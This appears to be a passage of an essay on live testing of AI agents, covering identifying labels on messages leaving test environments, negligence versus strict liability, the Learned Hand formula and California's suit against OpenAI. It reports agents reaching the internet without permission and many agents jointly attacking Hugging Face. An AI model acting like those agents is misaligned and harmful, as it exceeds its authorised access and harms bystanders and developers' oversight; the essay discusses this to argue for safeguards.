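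*ZMap* (Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013) recommends that researchers who scan the whole internet for security flaws show on the scanning computer who is running the scan and why, and let people opt out. An agent's test environment could help bystanders in a similar way by adding a name, a contact address and a test number to every form or message that leaves it. With that information, Philadelphia's police could have dismissed the tip at once and told Anthropic about the problem in July.

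Such a label would spoil an experiment that depends on people not knowing they are dealing with an AI. Most agent tests don't have this problem, because the researchers want to know what the agent does, not how strangers respond. The software should add the label after the agent has written its message, so that the label doesn't influence the agent or depend on its cooperation.

### Who pays for the harm

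If a live test harms a bystander, the AI Act makes the developer liable under existing EU and national law. These laws often require the injured person to show negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

The American judge Learned Hand expressed this idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose that blocking form submissions would cost €2,000, and that without the block a test has a 10% chance of causing €50,000 of damage. The expected loss is €5,000, so the developer should pay for the block. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but the formula shows why warnings matter. A developer that learns of an earlier near miss has to assume a higher P, and precautions that once seemed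 excessive become reasonable.

Foreseeability is also central to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). An AI safety group had already sued over the same attack, according to ABC News.

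Weeks before the attack, OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission, which makes it harder to argue that nobody could have expected further trouble. OpenAI could reply that unauthorised internet access is very different from hundreds of agents jointly attacking another company. This reply will be weaker for future tests as developers disclose more incidents.

Under negligence law, if a developer takes every reasonable precaution and its agent still deletes a stranger's data, the stranger bears the loss. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay. This seems fairer for live agent tests, because the developer chose to take the risk and expects to benefit from the results, while the stranger did neither. It would also give developers a financial reason to use an offline test whenever one would be enough.
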